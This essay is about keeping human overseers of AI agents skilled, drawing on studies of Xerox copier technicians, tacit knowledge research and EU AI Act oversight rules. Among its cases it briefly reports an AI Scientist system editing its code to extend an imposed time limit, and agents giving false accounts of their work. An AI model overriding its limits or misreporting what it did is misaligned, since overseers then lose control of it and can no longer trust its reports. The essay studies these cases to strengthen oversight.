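# What studies of repair technicians teach about keeping human overseers of AI competent

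## What must a person overseeing AI agents be able to do?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps with software tools, with little instruction along the way. Companies that use agents usually assign them an overseer, a person responsible for noticing, diagnosing and correcting an automated system's mistakes. People have mostly learned the skills this job requires by doing the work the agents now do. Researchers ran into the same difficulty decades ago in cockpits and control rooms and, less famously, among photocopier repair technicians.

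Suppose a team of four at a company that sells subscriptions online uses AI agents that make about thirty changes a day to the company's software. Before a change goes live, it has to pass several checkers, which are automated tools that inspect work for errors alongside or in place of a person. A team member asks an agent to make the invoice page load faster. The agent changes the program to store each customer's price instead of looking it up every time, and the change passes every checker. Customers who switch plans in the middle of a month now get invoices at the old price, but no test covers that case, and the error doesn't cause a crash or set off an alarm.

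Someone first has to notice a problem. Perhaps one of the four is reading refund requests on Thursday and thinks there are unusually many. She may not be able to say how many would be normal. Her sense of this is tacit knowledge, which people use in skilled work but have not put, or cannot fully put, into words.

The next step is diagnosis, which means working out what is causing a fault, as distinct from noticing it or making it go away. She can easily skip this step. If she tells an agent to correct the wrong invoices, it will, and the complaints will stop. But the stored prices will still be in the program, and the invoices will be wrong again the next time the company raises its prices. To diagnose the fault, she has to go through the hundred or so changes made since Monday and connect the odd totals to one that was meant to make the program faster and had nothing obvious to do with billing.

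Intervening means changing something so that the harm ends. She might undo the change, though by Thursday the agents may have built other changes on top of it. Stopping means halting the agents altogether. It takes the least knowledge of the four, since it can be done with a single button. Knowing when to press the button is harder, because halting over a trivial error wastes a day's work and halting late leaves more to untangle.

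Formal definitions of oversight tend to combine these abilities. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when risks call for it. They add that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. They also distinguish handover, where a human takes over because the system has failed or reached its limits, from the harder task of error detection, where the human has to spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The invoice fault is a case of error detection, because the agent never signalled trouble. Their definition does not treat diagnosis separately, although the choice between undoing a change and patching its effects depends on it.

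Gaube and colleagues expect several layers of oversight, in which some people correct single outputs, developers watch how the system behaves over weeks, and compliance officers enforce rules. In a team of four, the same people do all of this. If they also stop writing billing code themselves, they risk deskilling, which means that a person or job loses skill through disuse or because someone redesigned the work to need less of it.

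### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Researchers can learn what overseers do through ethnography, which involves spending long periods among people at work and recording what they do and say. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, draws on this kind of fieldwork. Passi and Singh followed a team of biologists and computer scientists who test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex handle ordinary laboratory tasks. The team writes repeatable tasks (run an analysis, draw a plot, update a results file), runs the agents under fixed conditions, and then reads the outputs and logs.

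In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off, averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. It returned a tidy file with values inside the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first counted this as a success. When they went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent them all, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

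This was auditing afterwards, the first of the primer's three oversight practices, and it worked because someone read the record. Reading the record can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log. Passi and Singh argue that asking an agent to explain itself doesn't avoid this work, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An audit also happens after the event, so in the invoice case the customers already have their bills.

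The second practice, monitoring the agent live, catches trouble earlier but leaves less time to think. In one task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging at each moment. Ryo first checked a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. A person who knows how flies walk can check this in a few seconds. But the same task could contain an error that this plot wouldn't show. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs and the legs still alternate.

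Passi and Singh conclude that live monitoring should direct overseers' attention to a few cues that matter for the method, because showing them everything the agent does would overwhelm them. That seems right, though there is less evidence for it than for auditing, because this team did not watch its agents as they ran. The case also shows that when overseers rely on cues, somebody has to know which errors each cue would miss.

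The third practice, steering, means setting hard limits and giving guidance about how to do the task before the agent starts. Hard limits include which files the agent may open or how much computing time it may use. These limits can fail. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist" in 2024, the system ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it.

Guidance has a different problem, and the laboratory argued at length about how much to give. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose the method, and it could choose wrongly. A full prompt, with intermediate steps and helper code, could "smuggle a solution", as the project's supervisor put it, because the scientists would have done the hard part before the agent began. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run. The software team could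 have prevented its fault by instructing the agent never to store prices, but only if one of the four had thought of it beforehand.

From these cases and earlier research Passi and Singh set out four components of effective oversight:

- Knowledge of what the system can do, how it works and how it tends to fail.
- Observation of its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
- Control over its tools, its access to data and the actions it may take without asking.
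- Intervention in time to pause, redirect or reverse the work before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. Yet in the agent systems covered in the primer, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation box takes far less design work than an understandable record of the agent's actions. An overseer with little more than a pause button can end up in what the primer, borrowing a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for failures that others shaped.

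A company can buy or configure much of this, and a permission setting stays as someone left it. But knowledge of how the billing code works, or how a fly walks, exists in particular people and can fade. The people checking the agents' work in the laboratory cases relied on such knowledge throughout. Ryo could object to the stand-in fly because he knew how his field does the calculation. He and his colleagues had also designed the tasks, knew roughly what the answers should be, and had time to read the logs. Few software teams with thirty changes a day have these advantages. The cases also come from a single laboratory, and they show that such failures happen but not how often.

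The primer asks organizations to give overseers time, training, authority and relevant expertise, and notes that repeated encounters with failure can improve people's understanding of where agents go wrong. It says much less about how overseers can keep that understanding when failures become rare, although Passi and Singh warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent.

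### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Agents that edit billing software are not clearly covered. The Act is still useful here because legislators had to specify what an overseer must be able to do.

*Article 14*, in the current text on the European Commission's website, lists what overseers must be able to do. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that supplies the system, which must deliver it in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong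 advice and to miss problems it does not flag. The list covers noticing, intervening and stopping, but includes diagnosis at most by implication, in a phrase about "detecting and addressing" dysfunctions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use an AI system, to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Neither article sets a level of competence, a test for it or an interval for retesting, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. On a strict reading, a company may be in breach as soon as its overseers' skill lapses, but without some measure of skill, neither the company nor a regulator would know when that had happened.

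It is not yet settled how regulators will measure an overseer's competence. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works in practice. An overseer could presumably satisfy a checklist with a training certificate from three years ago, whereas an experiment that presented them with faulty output could show whether the training had lasted.

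The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, goes further. It argues that the Act largely assumes a stable relation between human competence and machine capability, although people stay competent only while they practise, and AI is now doing the work that gave them practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial control rooms in 1983. The article's evidence is weaker than it sounds. Its figure of around 55% errors, from flight-simulator studies, concerns pilots who failed to check an automated aid. This is automation bias, which could affect pilots whose flying skills had not declined. For the loss of skill itself, the article offers a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI drafted. It is plausible that skills decline this way, but the size of the effect needs to be measured.

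Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

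The same amendment loosened the duty on "AI literacy", which already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on both oversight articles. These could set out how overseers should stay competent, but until they are issued each company has to work that out for itself.

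### Why repair technicians are a useful comparison

The photocopier trade might be one place to look for an answer. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto hired Julian Orr in 1979 to give technical support, and by 1984 he was studying the company's service technicians as an anthropologist (Books in Progress website). Orr (2000) writes in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* that the technicians' work begins after a technology is in use and has run into problems.

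By then the easy remedies have often failed. In 1993 the company gave some technicians laptops with an expert system, a program meant to diagnose faults by following rules. It solved the problems its makers had programmed into it, but those were not the majority of problems in the field, and Orr and the people he knew saw it solve only one real fault. The software team's checkers are similarly limited. They catch the errors that somebody foresaw, and the four people have to deal with the rest.

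Technicians also answer for machines they did not design. The company sold one small copier as able to print on card, but after about a month the feeder wore down and the card began to jam. A full rebuild would have fixed this, but the technicians had neither the time nor the parts budget to do it as often as the machine needed, and they had to explain the problem to the customer. The four overseers did not train the model inside their agents and cannot repair it, but they will still get the call about the invoices.

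According to Orr and Crowfoot, the company's official view was that a technician needed only to know how to read and use hand tools, because the service manuals would direct everything else. If that had been true, technicians could have lost their diagnostic skill without harming the company. A firm that thinks of oversight as clicking "approve" is making the same assumption about its overseers. Orr thought the technicians knew what a machine actually did in a customer's office and the many ways it went wrong there, which even the engineers did not. The engineers knew its intended behaviour and the odds of each kind of failure.

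The comparison has limits. A technician can open a copier and watch it run, and a given type of copier keeps breaking in much the same ways for years. The model inside an agent may change within months, and an agent can give a fluent but false account of what it did. Technicians also spent their days on broken machines, whereas someone overseeing good agents may go weeks without meeting a serious fault.

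## How do repair technicians diagnose faults the manual does not cover?

Julian Orr, an anthropologist who had learned a technician's skills in the military, trained in copier repair before he began observing copier technicians at work. According to Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, he spent three weeks at the Xerox training centre in Leesburg, Virginia, learning to service the 1075, a mid-sized copier introduced in 1982. The 1075 ran diagnostic checks on itself and logged its errors and use. Its designers had expected customers to make fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some made six or seven times as many, and the machines soon began to fail in ways nobody had planned for.

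Orr then went out on service calls with the technicians and sat with them at meals, where they talked about copiers almost constantly. He needed the training to follow them, because their jargon was so compressed that an outsider might not have recognised that they were telling stories. In *Talking about Machines*, his book on this work, Orr (1996) argues that the talk is part of the repair. Technicians diagnose a fault by putting together a coherent description of the faulty machine, and they do much of this aloud.

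Geiger notes in a review, *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, that the book opens with five scenes from the field and looks at the job entirely from the worker's side. This kind of evidence shows what technicians looked at first during a diagnosis and what changed their minds, but not how often they succeeded or whether the ones who talked more fixed machines faster. Orr was also on Xerox's payroll and had more in common with the technicians than with their managers. Many at headquarters took the same findings as proof that technicians wasted paid time chatting, and the fieldwork alone could not have shown whether they were right.

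Most faults needed little discussion. Orr later wrote that technicians spend fairly little time on diagnosis, because most problems are routine and they recognise them almost at once. His main finding concerns the problems that are not routine.

### Building an account of the machine

A technician starts with clues such as the customer's complaint, an error code, the machine's log, a few spoiled copies, and the noises the copier makes as it runs. Geiger reports that most diagnostic work depended on touch and hearing, which are difficult to teach in writing. Any of these clues may mislead. In *Design by Anecdote*, Orr and Crowfoot (1992) call the technicians' understanding "fragile" because they can only sometimes get accurate information about the machine, and can't always tell what it means when they do.

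The technician tries to use clues such as error codes and spoiled copies to explain what state the machine is in and how it got there. A clue that doesn't fit the explanation counts against it. If the error code points to the power supply but the spoiled copies point to the paper feed, either the machine has two faults or one of the clues is misleading.

In a hard case, a technician may know many facts about the machine that don't make sense together, and collecting more may not help. Orr found that in most of the hard diagnoses he observed, the technicians found the answer by reinterpreting facts they already had. The new interpretation gave them something new to investigate, and they went back to the machine to test it.

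He thought this was one reason technicians liked to tackle hard problems in pairs. A second person sees the same facts differently, and it is easier to try out an interpretation on somebody else than to argue with oneself. But they rarely had the chance. Orr and Crowfoot describe technicians who worked mostly alone in other people's offices, each responsible for particular machines scattered around a district. They could seldom reach each other until an experiment gave some of them portable radios. More often, a technician discussed the problem with colleagues over lunch. Geiger notes that some members of a team were better than others at certain kinds of fault, and everyone knew whose help they were likely to need.

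Technicians who are stuck often tell each other short accounts of hard diagnoses, which Orr called war stories. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) quotes Orr's explanation that recalling a more or less similar case is "a way of pushing the facts around" to see whether they can be read another way. A war story also has an advantage over an error code because the listeners know the teller and can judge how far to trust that person's competence.

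Orr and Crowfoot say that a story's setting matters as much as its technical facts. If the teller mentions which machine it was and what state it was in, the listener can see why the facts are believable and how they fit with what he or she already understands. But the teller only knows the lesson to be true in that situation, so anyone who uses the story in a different office has to work out whether the two situations are alike. This is fairly easy in conversation. Orr noticed that tellers kept their stories very short, but went back and added detail if a listener looked confused.

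Technicians also told war stories long after the repair. They shared responsibility for their team's calls, so each of them gained if the others could handle more problems. They also wanted credit, because skill was the only source of status in the group and nobody would hear of a brilliant repair done alone unless the technician talked about it. The wish for credit probably skewed what they passed on. They liked strange faults best and left out the ones that everyone could fix. They did laugh about mistakes, but someone trying to impress colleagues has little reason to mention a machine they never understood.

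### The dicorotron story

One of the war stories that Orr recorded takes less than a minute to tell. Brand reprints it in full and explains the jargon.

The Xerox 1075 copier formed its images with electric fields managed by four parts called dicorotrons, which sometimes shorted. At first, a short could burn out a circuit board, which left the technician a damaged part to find. Xerox then redesigned the board to survive. After that, a short instead tripped a safety cut-out in the low-voltage power supply and crashed the whole machine. When the machine came back up, it displayed the error code E053.

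The error code E053 indicated a blown circuit breaker, which could have many causes. The manual listed components to replace for this code, but the dicorotrons weren't among them. A technician who followed the manual could spend hours replacing parts while the copier kept crashing. Occasionally the machine also displayed a second code, F066. The manual's entry for F066 pointed to the dicorotrons, but the code appeared so irregularly that it looked like a false reading.

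The teller and a colleague named Weber had spent four hours on this fault. They kept running the machine until it showed error codes E053 and F066 together. Then they checked the dicorotrons, found a dead one and replaced it, and the copier ran fine.

The diagnosis wasn't elegant. They found the decisive clue through persistence, and spent eight hours of labour between them on one bad part. The case fits Orr's point about reinterpretation only loosely, because they needed a new fact, the F066, though they also had to take it seriously when it appeared.

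Their colleagues could still learn a good deal from the story. A technician who has heard it and later sees E053 on a machine with the new board can check four dicorotrons before replacing anything else. If that isn't conclusive, it is worth crashing the machine a few more times to see if F066 appears. The technician also knows that the short causes the cut-out, which causes the crash, and so understands that E053 is misleading because it identifies the breaker that tripped rather than the cause. This could help with other faults that trip the same breaker. The technician also has reason to suspect, more generally, that an upgrade can replace a familiar symptom with a more obscure one.

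The manual's entry for F066 was correct, but a technician could use it only after seeing the code, and the entry for E053 led technicians away from the fault. Xerox could have added a line about dicorotrons to the E053 entry, but that would have left out the chain of causes and solved only this one problem, until the next modification created another. Orr observed that by the mid-1980s individual copiers had become quite idiosyncratic and new kinds of failure appeared continuously, so a manual was bound to lag behind.

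The software team's invoice fault came about in a similar way. The agent had improved one part of the program, and the fault appeared in another part that seemed unrelated.

### Technician, customer and machine

Many copier faults started outside the copier. Orr came to see the technicians' job as looking after a triangle of technician, customer and machine, in which trouble could start with any of the three, though Xerox officially regarded it as rote repair of identical broken machines. About half the problems came from misuse. Customers bought cheap toner, or loaded paper with the curl facing the wrong way (the right way differed from one copier to another). Some cleared a jam and forgot to put a baffle back, which changed the temperature of the paper and caused more jams. Others fed in paper that had already been through the machine. It was slightly oily and made the rollers too slippery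 to grip.

These customers weren't necessarily careless or slow. In 1983 Lucy Suchman, then an intern at Xerox's research centre, filmed two eminent computer scientists failing for more than an hour and a half to copy an article on a supposedly user-friendly Xerox machine.

On one call, Orr watched a technician begin by going through the waste bin. People keep their good copies and throw away the bad ones, so the customer has already set aside a sample of the machine's failures. The technician looks for what the bad copies have in common, and in this case they showed that the machine had a different problem from the one the customer had reported. The bin is a good source because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or choice of words, or on whether the machine's designers thought to log the fault.

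Customers were the technicians' main source of information, and sometimes the only one, so technicians put a lot of effort into teaching them how to describe a fault. Users had to learn, for example, not to say "collator" when they meant the recirculating document handler, which was at the other end of the machine. They also learned to notice the condition of their originals, where the paper had stopped, and when in the cycle the trouble began. With a description like that, a technician could sometimes solve the problem over the telephone. Some customers didn't want to learn this, and the technicians had to coax them. Technicians worried more about a colleague upsetting a customer than about the colleague damaging the machine, because the machine would be easier to repair than the relationship with the customer.

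A popular story among the technicians Orr knew was about a copier that suddenly began making very faint copies. The technician could find no cause, and finally changed the toner because there was nothing left to try. This fixed the copier, but the technician was unhappy because neither the fault nor the fix made sense. Then a user mentioned that he had recently refilled the toner bottle, which customers were supposed to replace, and showed the technician the bottle he had refilled it from. It held toner for a different machine, in which all the electrical charges were reversed, so it could never have worked in this one.

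The toner story is a better example of reinterpretation than the dicorotron case, because the faint copies and the successful cure were already known and a bystander's remark made sense of both. Orr thought such problems were especially hard because technicians tended to think only about the machine and its possible faults. They told the story to remind themselves to look further. Orr saw the same thing on another call, where the fault lay in how the copier responded to one set of originals. The technician told him that they would never have understood it without meeting the user and seeing the originals.

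### Manuals that leave out the reasons

The technician who changed the toner had fixed the copier without understanding it. Xerox designed its manuals to make that the normal way of working. Orr called them directive documentation, meaning manuals that give the technician the next step without explaining how the machine works. The 1075's manual had a set of "Fault Isolation Procedures", each a decision tree in which the result of one test determined the next step. In the procedure for copies that came out too dark, most of the tests led to other procedures on other pages.

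Earlier manuals and courses had explained the principles on which the machines worked. Xerox moved away from this so that it could use service staff with less skill and experience. Brand places the change after 1975, when the Vietnam War ended and the supply of technicians with military training ran out. The plan to hire less skilled people soon lapsed, but the manuals did not change back. Orr suspected that managers also wanted to control the knowledge the job required because this gave them more control over the technicians.

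Manuals of this kind predate Xerox's. *Fully Proceduralized Job Performance Aids* (Joyce, 1973) is a handbook on how to write them, produced for a US Air Force research laboratory. Using them is reasonable, because if most faults are routine, a good decision tree should get a beginner through most calls, and customers get much the same service whichever technician comes. But experienced technicians hardly need help with routine faults, and the tree stops being useful at about the point where they do need help.

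Accounts differ on how much the technicians used the manuals. John Seely Brown, who later directed the research centre, remembered that technicians thought it looked foolish to walk in carrying a big encyclopedia. Geiger's milder summary is that novices used the manuals and others turned to them as a last resort. Orr found that when technicians did follow a procedure, they tried to work out what each test was for, partly because customers wanted to hear what had gone wrong and what the technician had done about it. Understanding the tests also helps if the decision tree runs out after nine tests and the machine is still broken. A technician who knows what each test checked can then reason from nine findings instead of having to start again, like someone who only followed the arrows.

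The technicians had a low opinion of the documentation, except for the schematics, which showed how the copier's electrical, electronic, mechanical and air-driven parts connected. They thought the schematics were accurate and used them to trace how a fault in one place could produce a symptom in another. Someone baffled by E053 could in principle have followed the wiring back from the tripped breaker. As long as a schematic matches the machine, it remains useful for faults its makers never imagined, though it doesn't list the steps to take.

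When nothing else worked, the technicians tried what they called shotgunning, swapping in new parts until the problem went away. Sometimes following the manual led them to do this, as with E053. For one fault, the recommended fix was to replace every circuit board in the machine, which was so expensive that nobody would ever have done it.

Technicians disliked shotgunning because they learned nothing from it that would help the next time. Without knowing the cause, they couldn't prevent the fault from coming back or give a colleague useful advice about it. After replacing four parts at once, they couldn't even tell which one had mattered, though replacing one at a time and testing after each would have shown them. If something else in the machine had destroyed the old part, it could well destroy the new one too. The technicians still preferred shotgunning to leaving a customer with a broken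 copier, which they considered unacceptable.

Researchers at Xerox's research centre believed that the manuals would have ruined the business if every technician had obeyed them. When the procedures ran out, the rule was to replace the whole machine, and the researchers thought that following this rule would have driven customers away. They had argued with the service managers for years. Their view is plausible, but the company never had the chance to test it, because technicians kept diagnosing faults themselves and hid their private notes from the inspectors.

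### Technicians outside Xerox

All of this evidence comes from one company, whose technicians had an unusual history. Many had spent years on the Xerox 4000, a notoriously unreliable copier that came out in 1970 and stayed in use far too long. Orr thought that working on the 4000 had made the technicians who succeeded with it resourceful and had got them into the habit of sharing what they knew. Technicians who had started on a more reliable copier might have had fewer problems to discuss. Nearly all the technicians had also grown up tinkering with machines, half had studied technical subjects at junior college, and a fifth had military training. Orr's study is therefore better evidence of how skilled people stay skilled than of how beginners become skilled.

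Working conditions varied even within Xerox. For the radio experiment in Colorado, Orr spent three weeks with four groups of technicians, two of them rural. A rural technician might look after 30 or 40 types of machine, with only one or two machines of some types in the whole territory, and spend much of the day driving. Such technicians would seldom see the same fault twice and could rarely meet a colleague for lunch.

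Barley (1996), in *Technicians in the Workplace*, built a general model of what technicians do from ethnographies in several fields, including medicine, laboratory science and computer support. Like the copier technicians, the people in these studies relied heavily on knowing whom to ask and on what they had learned on the job, such as how to read slight differences in a material or an instrument. This suggests that Orr's findings aren't peculiar to photocopiers. But the two bodies of work aren't fully independent. Orr's *Talking about Machines* (2016 edition) opens with a piece by Barley, and as Cox points out, Orr took his idea of an "occupational community", a group whose shared job gives them a shared way of thinking, from a 1984 paper that Barley co-wrote.

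*Working Knowledge*, a 1987 book by the sociologist Douglas Harper, is a more distant comparison. Harper studied Willie, a mechanic who repaired Saabs and farm machinery in a small shop in northern New York State. He photographed Willie at work, then used the pictures to get him to explain what he had been doing. Willie judged metal and engines largely by feel and sound, much as Geiger describes the copier technicians doing, and he understood how things worked well enough to improvise when there was no standard repair. But he ran his own shop and had no team of equals to swap war stories with. His is only one case, but it suggests that a person with enough varied work can become a very good diagnostician without such a team.

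A little support also comes from outside the repair trades. Doty (2003), writing about storytelling in organizations, recalled that an account of Xerox technicians reaching a diagnosis through stories had matched her own experience as a line manager. This is an anecdote, and managers who enjoy stories may be especially likely to find such an account convincing.

Many of Orr's readers treated storytelling and community as things an organization could encourage for their own sake. Ten years after the book came out, Orr (2006) argued in *Ten Years of Talking About Machines* that the technicians' learning, stories and community all derive from the work and cannot be considered without it. If he is right, a company that wants its staff to share repair stories has to make sure they still have hard faults to work on.

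## How much of a technician's knowledge can be written down?

Xerox technicians passed on most of what they learned by talking, so it rarely reached many colleagues. Tom Ruddy, a Xerox manager interviewed for destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips*, estimated that a war story reached perhaps ten or fifteen people, while the company had 24,000 technicians worldwide (25,000 according to Brand). When Orr told audiences how much these stories mattered, many of them responded, apparently automatically, that someone should collect them, preferably in a database. Cox quotes this remark as a prediction of what Xerox went on to do. How well such a collection could work depended on why the technicians' knowledge wasn't already in writing.

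### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension*, the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained this by how people direct their attention. Someone using a skill relies on many details while attending to something else. A batsman watches the ball, and he misses if he looks at his bat instead. A cyclist may ride perfectly well even if he can't describe how he keeps his balance, or describes it wrongly. Researchers can put some of the movements into words, but Polanyi thought such descriptions were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered each movement still has to discover how to combine them.

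Polanyi thought people recognised things in much the same way. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi also used the example of medical diagnosis. A textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but students can't use the list until they have learned at the bedside what those symptoms are like. Any instruction leaves a gap of this kind, which the reader has to close without the writer's help.

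Xerox's manuals had such gaps too. A procedure for fixing copies that are too dark is useful only to someone who can tell when a copy is too dark, though most people can learn that in a morning. Polanyi's argument shows that there will always be gaps, but not which ones a trained reader will hardly notice and which ones no reader could fill.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by taking part in the community's life.

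In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins adds that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told. He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that no one can yet foresee a way to spell out collective knowledge. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge which variations in a loaf are acceptable, because that depends on what people accept as good bread.

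Copier repair probably involves all three kinds. Knowledge of the link between error code E053 and a shorted dicorotron was relational, since a technician could explain it in a minute but Xerox had left it out of the manual. A technician's feel for a worn part is at least partly somatic. Judging whether a slightly grey copy will do for a particular law firm seems collective. But Collins points out that the three usually occur together and feel the same to a person who lacks them. Someone may have to try writing the knowledge down to find out which kind it is.

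### Laboratories that tried to copy a laser

Collins drew these distinctions long after the study that first led him to the problem. That study, *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), followed British physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The Canadian laser worked at full atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work much above half an atmosphere, because the electricity tended to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. The new laser was also small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

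In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he later did the same at five laboratories in North America. Much had already been written about the laser, but nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. They also had to learn from someone who had built one. Collins twice heard of attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

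Secrecy caused some of the trouble. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done it, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed.

The builders also didn't know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a property that affects how quickly the current can change. People thought the inductance was insignificant at the time, so nobody would have thought to mention it in a report. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory spotted it only because of his previous experience.

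In another case the information misled people. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine them that precisely found it impossible, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

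Collins argued in 1974 that all knowledge rests partly on rules that people may be unable to formulate even in principle. His own examples don't require so strong a claim, and he later concluded that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that it could be put into words but hadn't been passed on. For example, "rough electrodes will do" is easy to write down, but somebody had to discover it and then realise that others needed to hear it.

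Collins also acknowledged choosing a field that suited his argument, one so new that few of the scientists could have learned its tricks during their training. Scientists wrote the early articles mostly to establish that they had been first, so readers' failure to build from them is weak evidence that good instructions would fail. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special tool. One American laboratory planned to follow it but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt had succeeded.

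### From an expert system to colleagues' tips

For Xerox's first attempt, researchers at its Palo Alto centre spent several years developing Rapper, an expert system that covered every fault in the standard documentation. They showed it to some technicians in 1991. According to Brand, the technicians called it ingenious but doubted it would be much use, because they already knew how to find and fix the common faults it dealt with. They had only seen a demonstration, and nobody measured how much Rapper would have helped. But the manuals it was based on had the same weakness, because they too dealt with common faults that technicians could already fix.

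The researchers then reversed the plan and asked technicians to write down their own solutions. Xerox headquarters would not pay for this, so Olivier Raiman, the main designer, took the project to his native France, where the French company and the research centre shared the cost. The technicians there told him at first that they didn't want to share tips, because Xerox compared the districts' performance. Raiman noticed that they told each other war stories anyway, and concluded that they did want to share.

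The team gave an early version, called Colombus, to 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar technicians who didn't have it. After two months, the group with the tips had about 10% lower parts costs and about 10% shorter service times. The groups did not differ significantly in unscheduled calls, interrupted calls or callbacks, which are return visits after a failed repair. So the faster repairs don't seem to have been careless, but they don't seem to have lasted longer either.

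The trial is decent evidence that the tips saved something, but it is poor evidence of how much. Some of the controls borrowed laptops from colleagues in the other group and could read the tips. If the tips were useful, this narrowed the measured gap, and the real benefit was larger than 10%. Other weaknesses could have made the benefit look too large. Everyone knew who had the new tool, and people who have just received training and attention from researchers may work harder for two months. Matching can also miss differences in enthusiasm or skill. The people who designed the system also ran the test. With only 40 technicians on each side, chance could account for part of the difference.

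### How Eureka worked

Xerox France gave the system, by then called Eureka, to all of its 1,300 technicians. Each tip described a problem, its cause and the solution. Brand reprints one about a copier that jammed on coated paper and displayed a message that the paper was too narrow. In fact, the paper was too flat or curled the wrong way, so the sheets went in at an angle. The technician who wrote the tip told colleagues to load this paper with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught", and to show the customer how to check for curl. As a last resort, they could coat a part of the paper path with antistatic fluid, which would last 10,000 to 15,000 copies. He gave his name and employee number, and invited questions.

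Xerox had left the middle part, the cause, out of its directive manuals. A technician who knows that the sheets are going in crooked can ignore the message about narrow paper and may recognise the same problem with a different paper in a different tray.

A tip's author first took it to a local expert on the subject, and the two improved it together. Technicians and engineers then reviewed it centrally and accepted it, rejected it or removed it as a duplicate, calling in product specialists if they disagreed. Much of this depended on the most experienced technicians, known as "tigers", whose job already included teaching and advising the others.

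Xerox France offered to pay for tips. The technicians helping to design the Eureka system declined because they thought people would write too many poor ones, and asked for tips to carry their authors' names instead. One veteran had stopped submitting ideas after someone else got credit for his. He had sent in a more efficient way to install a machine, heard nothing for six months, and then saw it in a company bulletin under the name of the person who had taken his call. A Canadian technician who contributed tips to Eureka was surprised to get a standing ovation for them at a company meeting.

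Within a year, the French technicians were together adding about one approved tip a day, and each was consulting the database more than twice a week on average. Only about a fifth of them had contributed a tip. The designers had expected technicians to use the database when everything else had failed, but many checked it before leaving for a call so that they could bring the right part. Others used it to help them think through a problem. Yamauchi, Whalen and Bobrow (2003), in *Information use of service technicians in difficult cases*, found that technicians facing a difficult fault sometimes followed the company's written procedures, but more often gathered scraps of information from colleagues, tips and other sources. The researchers called this "gleaning", and tips were short enough to be used this way.

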